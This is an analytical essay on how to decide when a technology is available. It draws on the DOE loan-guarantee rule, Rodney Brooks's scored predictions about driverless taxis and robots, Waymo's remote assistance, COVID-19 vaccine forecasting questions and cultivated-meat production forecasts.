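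S₂ − S₁ = Σ w₁(u₂ − u₁) + Σ (w₂ − w₁)u₂.

The first sum is the effect of technologies that change class, and the second is the effect of a different mix. The figures in this example are invented:

| Technology | Share of cuts, first edition | Share of cuts, second edition | On the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind and electric cars | 50% | 57% | Yes, in both editions |
| A new battery | 8% | 8% | Only in the second |
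| Steel made with hydrogen | 20% | 17% | No |
| Carbon dioxide capture from air | 22% | 18% | No |

The share from new technology falls from 50% to 35%. The battery accounts for 8 of these 15 percentage points and the changed mix for 7, although the steel and capture technologies have made no progress. If the battery changed class only because an assessor reread the same evidence, none of the fall reflects technical progress.

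The 15-point fall probably reflects both progress and a change in the mix of technologies. Chinese companies began selling small cars with sodium-ion batteries around the end of 2023, after several years of development, so that technology did move towards the market. But the IEA also reduced the role of some less mature technologies. Between the 2021 and 2023 editions of its plan, the amount of carbon dioxide captured in 2050 fell from 7.6 billion tons to about 6 billion, and hydrogen use in that year fell from about 530 million tons to about 430 million. Some ways of capturing carbon and making hydrogen are already on the market, so these totals do not show how much of the fall came from the change in mix.

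When a technology moves up a class, a reader can check whether the technology itself has changed by looking for a dated event, such as a new plant, a first customer or a test result. For example, a cement plant at Brevik in Norway began capturing carbon dioxide at full scale in 2025. If nobody can point to such an event, probably only the classification has changed.

### Three facilities for five years

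A government that subsidizes new technologies needs a rule for when a technology stops being new. The US Department of Energy guarantees loans for energy projects, and one part of the programme is for technologies that are new or significantly improved compared with commercial ones already in service. The department said in 2007 that one of the programme's two main goals is to encourage commercial use of such technologies in the United States.

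The Department of Energy's *Loan Guarantees for Clean Energy Projects* (2023), Part 609 of Title 10 in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a technology as commercial once at least three facilities in commercial operation in the United States have each used it for the same general purpose for at least five years. The five-year period starts when the facility enters service or, if the owner added the technology to an older plant, when the plant resumes operation after testing.

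The thresholds of three facilities and five years lasted through several revisions and were still in the regulation in July 2026. An early wording from the Department of Energy required three "commercial projects", which had become "facilities that are in commercial operation" in Department of Energy (2017). The department revised the regulation in 2023 to carry out the Inflation Reduction Act and amended the definitions again on 28 October 2025.

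The definition gives no reason for either number, but both suit the programme. With three plants, a lender has some evidence that others can repeat the first success, and after five years it has several years of accounts to examine. Requiring many more plants would let the government keep supporting technologies that banks were already willing to finance.

Three plants are weak evidence of reliability. Even if all three work, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. The five years of operation help because they provide 15 plant-years. If no plant has failed in that time, and each year counts as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the yearly failure rate is 18%. That is far too high for a technology a country depends on, but the rule only has to establish that a technology no longer needs this kind of support.

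The department also sets a lower threshold by rejecting research, development and demonstration projects, as well as technologies that are not ready for commercial deployment. A technology therefore qualifies for this part of the programme between its demonstration and its fifth year in a third plant. Other parts of the programme have no such test, and "Energy Dominance Financing" projects, for example, can use entirely conventional technology.

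Two exceptions change the count. If regional differences significantly affect how a technology is used, it can still count as new with up to six projects, as long as no region has more than two. And a project that has received one of these loan guarantees counts as if it had been in commercial operation for five years, even if it has not started operating. This second rule makes sense as a way to stop one technology from taking too much of the support, but it means that three guarantees could make a technology legally commercial before any plant had opened.

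The AP1000 is a large nuclear reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. Whether it is commercial under the rule depends on what "technology" means. If the word means pressurized-water reactors in general, the AP1000 is commercial, because dozens of those have operated in the United States for decades. If it means this particular design, the AP1000 is still new. Two AP1000s entered commercial operation at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in July 2023 and April 2024, and they count as one facility or two depending on whether a facility is the site or the reactor. Four others have run in China since 2018 or early 2019, but foreign plants do not count.

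The Vogtle reactors had federal loan guarantees, so they count before they complete their five years in 2028 and 2029. Suppose that officials count them as two facilities and that a third AP1000 opens elsewhere in the United States in 2035. If the third reactor has no loan guarantee, the design would become commercial in 2040. If the department guarantees its loan in 2028, the design would become commercial that year, seven years before the reactor opens.

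## Driverless taxis, flying cars and home robots: Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight up to 2050. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has sold robots to factories and warehouses. Every January he publicly scores his predictions. Unlike Kahn and Wiener, he usually says which stage of availability he means. But he judges his own forecasts, and he has several times had to decide whether an event that resembled his prediction counted as fulfilling it.

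### "No earlier than" is a lower bound

Each prediction takes one of three forms. "No earlier than" (NET) a year means the event will not happen before that year. "By" a year means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" (NIML) means not before 2050, when Brooks will be 95. A few predictions combine the first two forms. For example, he expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

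A NET date is only a lower bound. NET 2036 means that P(T < 2036) is small, though Brooks doesn't say how small, and the event could come in 2036, in 2060 or never. He therefore judges a technology with that date possible but not probable by the end of 2035. We can't tell from a date of NET 2030 whether he would call a technology probable or only possible by the end of 2035.

Lower bounds are also easy to get right. Under the colour scheme in the first scorecard (Brooks 2019), a NET prediction is entirely accurate if the event has not happened before the stated year, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing very late dates. Brooks partly corrects for this by using pale blue for predictions that were technically right but where the event had still not happened years later. He gave this colour to his prediction of a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021), because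 nobody seemed to be working on one.

Brooks himself sometimes treats his NET dates as estimates. In his latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he writes that two of his dates for home robots are "in real danger" because no laboratory has demonstrated the robot yet. Slow progress can't make a lower bound wrong, so the remark makes sense only if he also expected the robots to arrive around those dates.

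### One technology, several dates

For two technologies Brooks gives a separate date for each threshold:

| Technology | Threshold | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flying car | Any US resident with enough money can buy one | NET 2036 |
| Flying car | 0.01% of US cars, or about 26,000 | NET 2042 |
| Flying car | 0.1% of US cars, or about 260,000 | NIML |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 |
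| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Expensive product | NET 2030 |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Affordable product | NET 2035 |

Brooks's dates for the first flying car on sale and the 26,000th are six years apart, but each is only the earliest date he expects, so he is not predicting a six-year gap. If the first one went on sale in 2040 and the number reached 26,000 in 2070, both predictions would be right and the gap would be 30 years. Six years would be remarkably fast, since the number would have to double about every five months. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer.

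The accuracy of Brooks's flying-car dates depends heavily on what counts as a flying car. In 2018 he required a vehicle that can drive anywhere a car can. After a few hours of training, someone without a pilot's licence must be able to travel about 100 miles in it, much of the way by air, in office clothes and without filing a flight plan. Since then the term has come to mean electric aircraft with several rotors that take off vertically and cannot drive. The head of a company that makes a single-seat model told Brooks in March 2026 that it had sold six, at $4 million each. If those machines count as flying cars that anyone with enough money can buy, his first date was wrong by ten years. By his own definition, nobody sells a flying car yet. He wrote that definition down in 2018, so readers can check that he did not invent it afterwards.

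Whether a home robot counts as available also depends on what it has to do. Brooks writes that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so home robots in general passed any reasonable numerical threshold long ago, but his prediction is about a robot that can cope with steps, clutter and narrow gaps. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he credits Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner from the company Matic with impressive navigation, but neither can handle a single step. He also excludes small four-legged robots, because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a home. By the summer of 2026 he still knew of no laboratory demonstration, so the first of his predicted dates has held.

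### The steps to a driverless taxi

Brooks divided driverless taxis into five steps:

- NET 2022: a service in one major US city, with marked pick-up and drop-off points and limits on weather and time of day
- NET 2025: such services in ten major cities, over larger areas, with cars that people also drive at other times
- NET 2028: such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities
- NET 2032: a service in one major city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere, even if only within a limited area
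- NET 2035: services on every street of Cambridgeport, in Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, in New York

His later scorecards give the first date as 2021, which makes no difference to the score.

Brooks set two further conditions outside the list. In 2018 he said that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. A year later he added that a service counts as driverless only if there is no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". He also objected to services that accepted only a small number of carefully approved passengers.

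Brooks predicted the steps in the wrong order. He expected driverless taxis with marked stops to spread to 50 cities before any city had a service without such stops. Instead, Alphabet's Waymo offered flexible pick-ups in San Francisco when it had driverless services in only three cities.

### What existed, and when

Driverless taxis passed the usual thresholds over almost forty years:

| Threshold | Date | What happened |
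|---|---|---|
| Car drives itself on a public freeway, with people aboard | 1987 | Ernst Dickmanns's van covered 20 kilometres near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour |
| First public-road ride with nobody at the wheel | October 2015 | A blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype |
| First paid public service without a driver | October 2020 | Waymo opened one in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona |
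| First thousand vehicles | By May 2025 | Waymo had 1,500 |
| Ten cities | February 2026 | Waymo added four cities, at first for selected passengers |
| Current fleet | September 2026 | Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities |

Several of these dates depend on how the technology is defined. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars. If a service has to operate in the centre of a major city, the first was probably run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, which charged for rides at night in San Francisco in 2022. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, reported that Cruise had only about 32 cars in the service and was losing $5 million a day. Cruise suspended its service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and General Motors closed the business in December 2024.

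The ten-city date also depends on how widely the service must be open. WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reports that Waymo at first admitted only a limited number of app users in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. According to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026), the company planned to open the service to everyone there later in the year. A forecaster who requires that anyone be able to order a ride would therefore use a later date.

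Waymo's fleet figures are approximate. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) put the fleet at 3,000 in February, and a software recall that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator two months earlier covered just over 3,000 vehicles. The September figures of more than 4,000 vehicles and 14 cities come from *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) also counts 14 cities, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas and notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size.

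None of this uncertainty affects the thousand-unit rule. Waymo owns its cars, but they carry paying members of the public, so each car in service counts as a working unit. Under this rule, driverless taxis have been a present technology in the United States since 2025 at the latest. The result would be different if the rule counted only cars that operate without any human help, and Brooks's main objection is that these cars still need it.

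### Does remote help break Brooks's condition?

When a Waymo car encounters something it cannot interpret, it can send a request for help to a person in a control centre. In Brooks's examples, that person tells the car to ignore a traffic light that is out because of a power cut, or to turn left instead of trying to turn right. Waymo also pays gig workers to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

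Waymo argues that this remote assistance is advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", and reports its claim that only a response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, whereas a taxi driver is present for the whole ride.

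Brooks replies that the industry promised cars that would need no human input. He calls what Waymo delivers "watered down autonomy", and argues that the cost of remote staff cuts into the savings that were supposed to make driverless taxis profitable. His best evidence that the cars still need people to keep moving, even if those people never steer, is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to remote staff. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

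How often the cars need help matters more than what the help is called, but there is little good data on it. Brooks (2025) cites reports of one intervention every mile or two, and his January 2026 scorecard says every few miles. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in February, so at one intervention every mile or two, each agent would have had to handle a request every 11 to 21 seconds, day and night. That is hard to believe, but Waymo hasn't published a rate that would settle the question. Markey (2026), a letter from US senator Edward Markey to Waymo, criticizes companies for disclosing little about how often remote staff intervene or whether they can take full control.

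Senator Markey's investigation partly supports each side. The report from his office (2026) describes the automated system as responsible for driving the vehicle, which supports Waymo. The accompanying summary, *The Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report* (2026), says remote help raises questions about "the true level of autonomy" that companies have achieved.

Waymo meets, or very nearly meets, the condition as literally worded in 2019, because a person who answers a car's question is not operating the car. Brooks now applies a stricter rule under which any real-time human help disqualifies a service. That rule is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether machines can drive unaided, but the looser one is more useful to a passenger, or to a taxi driver worried about work. Brooks could have avoided the dispute by setting a maximum intervention rate in 2018, such as one request per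 thousand miles. He now names the intervention rate as the key metric for these companies.

### How Brooks scores the taxis

Since January 2025, Brooks has put such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for events that look like what he predicted but differ from what everyone was promised. He used it for Waymo's service in San Francisco, which he said "looks and feels like" the service he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, but has humans in the loop. Waymo's service came eight years before that date. The latest scorecard appears to leave this prediction out of its count of those still open, and Brooks writes there that he wants to claim accuracy in such cases.

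The score depends on which rule a reader applies:

| Prediction | If remote help is acceptable | If any remote help disqualifies |
|---|---|---|
| First city, NET 2022 | Wrong if the suburbs of Phoenix count, otherwise right | Right |
| Ten cities, NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Right so far | Right so far |
| Any pick-up point in one city, NET 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Right so far |

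Brooks's second argument about the last row is that Waymo chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his own house. The company also cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. But the prediction allowed a restricted area, and human taxi drivers can't always stop at the door either. The looser rule is fairer here, because a service that most passengers would recognize as the one he described arrived far earlier than he thought possible.

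For his prediction about 50 cities, Brooks does accept remote help, as long as nobody sits in a front seat to supervise. He has already declared that prediction correct, 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. If he is right about the pace, accepting remote help makes little difference to this prediction, but accepting it for the NET 2032 prediction would make that one wrong.

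His confidence about the 50 cities now looks slightly premature. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 eight months later. If it keeps adding about nine every eight months, it will serve 32 at the end of 2027. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will pass 50 around mid-2027. The total also depends on how cities are counted. Waymo serves Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale as part of Phoenix, though each is itself one of the 100 biggest cities. Still, in February Waymo spoke only of laying the groundwork for "20+ cities", so 50 before 2028 is possible but not probable.

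### Elon Musk's million robotaxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The forecast had a number and a date, but Musk was counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, which a software update was supposed to turn into taxis.

Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so Elon Musk was not far off about the number of vehicles, although the older ones lacked the necessary hardware. The software was not ready, and none of the cars could legally or safely carry passengers without a driver. At the start of 2023 Brooks put the number of Tesla robotaxis at "still solidly zero". The forecast looks nearly right only if cars count as robotaxis before their software works.

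Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Musk said in October that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November that it would double, which would have meant about 60. RTTNews reported in September 2026 that Tesla offers driverless rides in several cities and named six. Brooks wrote that summer that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver aboard or in a car close behind. The two accounts conflict, unless Tesla removed the drivers in the meantime. Waymo already operates in all six cities, so Tesla's service does not add to the number of cities with driverless taxis.

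Musk was not unusual among industry executives. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that they had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none had come true. He is strict, as the dispute over remote help shows, but a more lenient judge would also reject many of the forecasts, because they were about cars that people could buy, and no company sells a car that drives without supervision wherever its owner wants to go.

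### Humanoid robots: announced, shipped and at work

The largest numbers that humanoid robot companies publish are plans. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, or roughly 13 million homes. Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

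Shipments are much smaller than the plans but well above a thousand. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each reported about 5,000 robots by the end of 2025, though AgiBot's total includes models on wheels. Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to keep widening until it covers robots with wheels, three arms or suction cups. He has an interest in the definition himself, because his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories between 2012 and 2018. If those count, humanoids were already available about ten years ago.

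Many of the humanoid robots shipped recently have gone to universities, research laboratories and entertainment companies. A robot that a laboratory buys is useful for experiments, but it is not evidence that humanoids can replace warehouse workers. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that makers considered their robots mostly not yet useful for industrial or domestic work. One founder, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

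The number in paid work is therefore much lower than the number shipped, though probably not zero. Brooks writes that the companies' robots "have not demonstrated any practical work", which is an overstatement. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has moved containers for a paying customer in a Georgia warehouse since 2024. But the fleet is small, does one task, and would not meet a threshold of a thousand working units.

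Remote control matters even more for home robots than for taxis. According to Brooks, the companies' current plans for robots in customers' homes all involve a remote human operator. A Waymo car still does the driving when a remote agent answers a question, but a person who moves a robot's arms through a headset is doing the housework. Such a robot would fail even the literal wording of Brooks's 2019 condition, and a count of a thousand of them would mostly measure how many operators the company had hired.

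## COVID-19 vaccines and cultivated meat: thresholds set by quantity

Forecasters set the availability threshold for vaccines and cultivated meat as an amount, in doses, people or tons, because these products can't be counted the way machines can. On a forecasting platform, a website where many people give probabilities for the same question, each question has a resolution criterion that specifies how to measure the amount.

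### How a platform writes the rule

Good Judgment, an American forecasting company, asked the same question about COVID-19 vaccines for 25 million, 100 million and 200 million people. In the 100-million version, Good Judgment asks when "enough doses of FDA-approved COVID-19 vaccine(s) to inoculate 100 million people" will "be distributed in the United States". The FDA is the US medicines regulator. The resolution criterion has six parts:

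| Part | What the 100-million question states |
|---|---|
| Event | Distribution of the doses, whether or not anyone has injected them |
| Quantity | Enough for 100 million people, so 200 million doses if each person needs two |
| Place | The United States |
| Deadline | A choice of answer periods, mostly two months long |
| Source | Credible public health bodies, such as the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
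| Unclear cases | Emergency authorization counts as approval, and so do doses distributed before approval |

"FDA-approved" normally means a full licence, which takes months longer than an emergency authorization. Good Judgment Open's 2020 question *How many COVID-19 vaccines will be approved and/or authorized for emergency use* covers both in its title. The answer on 31 March 2021 was three, but it would have been zero if the question had counted only full approvals.

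Even a careful rule can fail if its data source changes. Good Judgment Open's *When will the UK have vaccinated 80% or more* (2021) took the share of fully vaccinated adults from a government web page. In August 2021 the page began to include second doses given to people of any age, so its figures no longer matched the question. The organizers found the adult figures in the separate records of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They also obtained the adult population the government was using, 52,890,044, and announced that the threshold was now 42,312,036 people, nine days before the question closed.

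Sometimes a question can't be repaired. *When will 1bn people have been vaccinated against SARS-CoV-2* (2020), on Metaculus, another large platform, counted only vaccines that had shown an efficacy above 75% in a trial of more than 500 people. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous". The efficacy condition is a likely reason, since official totals often combined all vaccines, and trials of AstraZeneca's vaccine found efficacies both above and below 75%.

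For other questions, forecasters never settle on a rule for what counts. Open Philanthropy, which funded Good Judgment's vaccine forecasts, says in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* that it had not found a satisfactory way to ask when an "effective therapy" would arrive. The same problem affects forecasting platforms' questions about artificial intelligence.

### The forecasts for 25 million people

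Good Judgment asked its "Superforecasters" the 25-million question. These forecasters had been among the most accurate 1–2% in US government tournaments or had later excelled on its public site. The table shows their probabilities for distribution before 1 April 2021. The last two columns give the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

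| Date of forecast | Probability | Squared error if emergency authorization counts | Squared error if only full approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2020 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 27 May 2020 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| August 2020 | 49% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| September 2020 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| December 2020 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The April and August figures come from an article in the British magazine UnHerd, and the September and December figures come from a follow-up by the same writer, UnHerd (2020). The May figure is from Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020), which said the forecast was about a "widely available" vaccine. That overstated the threshold, since enough vaccine for 25 million people would cover about 8% of Americans.

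The first two American vaccines each required two doses, which put the threshold at 50 million doses. The United States passed it at the start of February 2021, so under the terms of the 100-million question, the event happened two months before the deadline. If "approved" had meant a full licence, it would not have happened until August, and the forecasters who said 5% would have looked very accurate.

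The rise from 5% to 98% suggests fairly strongly that the early forecasts were too low, though one question cannot rule out that something unlikely happened. If a well-founded forecast starts at probability p, its chance of ever reaching a higher value q is at most p/q, because a share q of the forecasts that reach q must come true, and only a share p of all the forecasts do. A well-founded 5% forecast would therefore reach 98% at most about once in twenty times.

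The writer in UnHerd suspects that the forecasters relied too much on how long vaccines normally take and on experts who were trying to keep expectations down. The writer had put the chance at 58% in August, with another 32% for the following six months. Metaculus users were also too pessimistic in spring 2020. Tamay (2020) asked them, in *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, when at least 10 million people would have received a vaccine. Their median answer was 8 September 2021, but Metaculus recorded the outcome as 30 January 2021. The two errors are not independent evidence of bad forecasting, because both groups were guessing about the same few trials.

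A smaller quantity does not always make a threshold easier to meet. In October 2020, Metaculus users gave a 27% chance that by 1 March 2021, 10 million people would have received a vaccine with a demonstrated efficacy above 75% (*Will a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine candidate that has demonstrated an efficacy rate >75%*, 2020). Good Judgment's forecasters had already given a 70% chance of enough vaccine for 25 million people by the end of that month. Metaculus' deadline was a month earlier, and its threshold required people to have been injected with a vaccine of high efficacy, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

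### When was there a vaccine?

Someone who said in mid-2020 that America would "have a vaccine" by the end of the year, or by the end of the following March, could have been right or wrong:

| Threshold in the United States | Date met | Forecast of "by end of 2020" | Forecast of "by end of March 2021" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial injection | 16 March 2020 | Right | Right |
| First emergency authorization | 11 December 2020 | Right | Right |
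| First public dose | 14 December 2020 | Right | Right |
| Enough distributed for 25 million people | Start of February 2021 | Wrong | Right |
| 25 million people fully vaccinated | About 1 March 2021 | Wrong | Right |
| Every adult eligible | 19 April 2021 | Wrong | Wrong |
| First full approval | 23 August 2021 | Wrong | Wrong |

The date of availability also depends on the country. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and gave the first public dose on 8 December. China had allowed its military to use a vaccine in June, and Russia registered one in August before testing it in a large trial.

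A wide forecast interval can hide ambiguity about what counts as approval. *A consensus of probabilistic predictions by experts and trained forecasters* (2020) asked 20 people when the FDA would approve a vaccine and, separately, when 100 million doses would be available. The median forecast for approval was January 2021, with an 80% interval from October 2020 to November 2021. That interval contains both the emergency authorization and the full licence, so the forecast was correct under either meaning.

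Officials also moved between thresholds. On 2 December 2020, Bay News 9 (2020) reported a federal plan to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. By 29 December, Fortune (2020) was describing the goal as 20 million doses distributed. About 11.4 million doses had been distributed, but only 2.1 million people had received one. The government had reached 57% of its goal if it counted every distributed dose, including those still in storage, but only about 10% if it counted people vaccinated.

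Good Judgment's choice of distribution was still reasonable for measuring supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday* (2021) describes separate Metaculus questions on supply and use. Users expected a vaccine to be available to any American adult by 19 May 2021, and half of the population to have had both doses of a two-dose vaccine by June. Every adult became eligible a month earlier than forecast, though many still had to wait for an appointment. The country did not reach the point where half of the population was fully vaccinated until early August, because by then too few people were willing to get the vaccine.

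The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a model based on expert interviews, gave a 50% chance that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine by the end of April 2021. It estimated that manufacturers would then probably need more than a year to make enough for the world's 50 million medical staff, and might not have enough for everyone until September 2023. The approval estimate was a few months too late, but the manufacturing estimate was much worse, since people worldwide had already received 100 million doses by early February 2021.

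The answer to the 100-million question may depend on how doses are counted. On 11 January 2021, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a 77% chance to April or May and about 10% to February or March. The United States passed 200 million doses, enough for 100 million people at two doses per person, around 1 April, almost exactly on the boundary between those ranges. But several million of those doses were of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which required only one per person. Counting each of those as enough for one person, the United States probably had enough for 100 million people in the last days of March.

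### Nine correct predictions about cultivated meat

On 19 December 2020, eight days after the FDA authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine, a private members' club in Singapore sold the first cultivated meat. Producers grow this meat from animal cells in steel tanks called bioreactors. The dish, a chicken nugget made by the American company Eat Just, was about 70% cultivated meat. It cost 23 Singapore dollars, about US$17, and Eat Just lost money on it.

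Companies had been promising such a sale for years. In *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, written for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Dullaghan (2021) collected 273 public predictions. Of the 84 that had come due, 75 had failed. He looked separately at 65 predictions that the meat would be on the market or in supermarkets. Nine were right and 56 were wrong, all because they were too optimistic. After more predictions came due at the end of 2021, the count was 10 right and 80 wrong.

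Even nine is a generous count. Three of the predictions were only lower bounds on when a product would arrive, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. A fourth was Eat Just's announcement that it would sell the nugget that same week. A fifth was for a "commercially viable" product, which is hard to reconcile with a nugget sold at a loss. The other four were made between 2016 and 2020, and two of those were for a product with a high price.

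The meat was hard to buy even after the first sale. The club later stopped serving the nuggets at its tables, and Dullaghan reports that it claimed to offer ten takeaway portions each Thursday. Volunteers tried twice to order some and failed both times.

Dullaghan warns that the 273 predictions are not a representative sample and that many are too vague to judge with confidence. Most came from companies, which need to attract investors, and people who thought the technology hopeless had little reason to publish a date. The record is a good reason to discount producers' claims about their own products, but it is much weaker evidence of how well forecasters with no financial stake would have done.

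### Probabilities for tons sold

Rethink Priorities then commissioned its own forecasts. Dullaghan and Zhang (2022), in *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, used annual sales as the threshold, because investors can subsidize a small amount of meat and make its price look competitive. More than 51% of the meat had to consist of cultivated animal cells, which excludes plant-based burgers with a little animal fat. Producers had to sell the stated quantity within some continuous 12 months before the deadline:

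| Sold in 12 months | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 tons | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million tons | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million tons | Not asked | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million tons | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

Every probability is below 50%, so cultivated meat is possible but not probable at each of these thresholds, though it has been a present technology since 2020 if the threshold is a first sale. Even the lowest quantity, 100,000 tons, is only 0.02% of the roughly 545 million tons of meat and seafood the world produces each year.

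The required growth is still steep. Dullaghan and Zhang think producers made less than one ton in 2021. Even starting from one ton, output would have to double about every seven months to reach 100,000 tons in 2031, or every 22 months to reach it in 2051. Solar power in 2004 was doubling about every 32 months, although from a much larger base.

The chance of 100,000 tons by the end of 2031 falls from 15% to 6% if the average wholesale price must also be under $10 a kilogram. Dullaghan thought a billionaire could reach 100,000 tons within 15 years by accepting enormous losses. That would meet the threshold for quantity alone without showing that the meat could compete with chicken.

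The percentages are less exact than they look. The panel's five highly ranked Metaculus forecasters and one cultivated-meat scientist worked separately for up to 15 hours each. Across the volume questions, their highest and lowest answers were 48 percentage points apart on average, and one forecaster gave a 92% chance of 100,000 tons by 2051. All six were told to assume that transformative AI would not arrive first.

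Dullaghan and Zhang combined the answers by converting each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), and taking the geometric mean. This gives very low answers a lot of influence. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the result is 9%, while the simple average is about 26%. The Unjournal's *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* later commissioned two outside reviews, after its organizers heard of promising developments from sources that might have had a stake in the industry. The reviewers thought the forecasts were probably too low, partly because of the small panel and this way of combining answers.

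### Cultivated meat in 2026

More than five years after the first sale, cultivated meat is legal in more places but still scarce. By the end of 2025, regulators in Singapore, the United States, Israel, Australia and New Zealand had cleared at least one product for people to eat. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023. Seven US states have passed permanent or temporary bans, including temporary ones in Texas and Indiana that run into 2027, so a product with federal clearance can still be illegal to sell in some states. Anyone forecasting that cultivated meat will be "legal in the United States" would need to specify whether federal clearance is enough.

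Cultivated meat output remains a tiny fraction of 100,000 tons. Nobody publishes a reliable world total, so the 2031 question will be hard to resolve if the result is close. In 2025 the Australian company Vow reported a single harvest of about half a ton, and meeting the lowest threshold would take 200,000 harvests of that size. Believer Meats built a factory in North Carolina with a capacity of about 12,000 tons a year, obtained US clearance in 2025 and closed before the end of that year. Meeting the lowest threshold would have taken more than eight such factories running at full capacity.

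### Why vaccines reached their quantity so quickly

The United States went from its first public dose to enough for 25 million people in about seven weeks, partly because the vaccines needed so little active ingredient. A dose of Pfizer's vaccine contained 30 micrograms of messenger RNA, and a dose of Moderna's contained 100 micrograms. If each company supplied half, the first 50 million doses contained little more than three kilograms of RNA. The manufacturers still had to produce the fatty particles that carry the RNA, fill the vials and keep them cold, but they did not need an industry on the scale of farming.

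Governments also paid for supply before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Live Science (2020) reported in autumn 2020 that manufacturers were already making many of the leading candidates, so that doses would be ready when the FDA authorized them. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2021) reports that by late January 2021 the US government was raising weekly deliveries from 8.6 million doses to at least 10 million. Health Policy Watch's *US now has enough vaccines for entire population* (2021) reports that by February the government had agreed to buy 600 million doses from the two companies. Patients paid nothing for the vaccines, and there was no cheaper substitute.

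Cultivated meat has a cheap competitor, and its ingredients are expensive. Dullaghan and Zhang quote a price of €227 a kilogram for pharmaceutical-grade lysine, one of the amino acids that cells need, against €3 for the grade used in animal feed. One of the main disputes about the technology is whether cells will grow well enough on the cheaper grade. The price of growth factors, the proteins that make cells multiply, would have to fall from as much as millions of dollars a gram to less than one dollar. Producers also need much larger bioreactors that stay sterile without the costly clean rooms of a drug factory.

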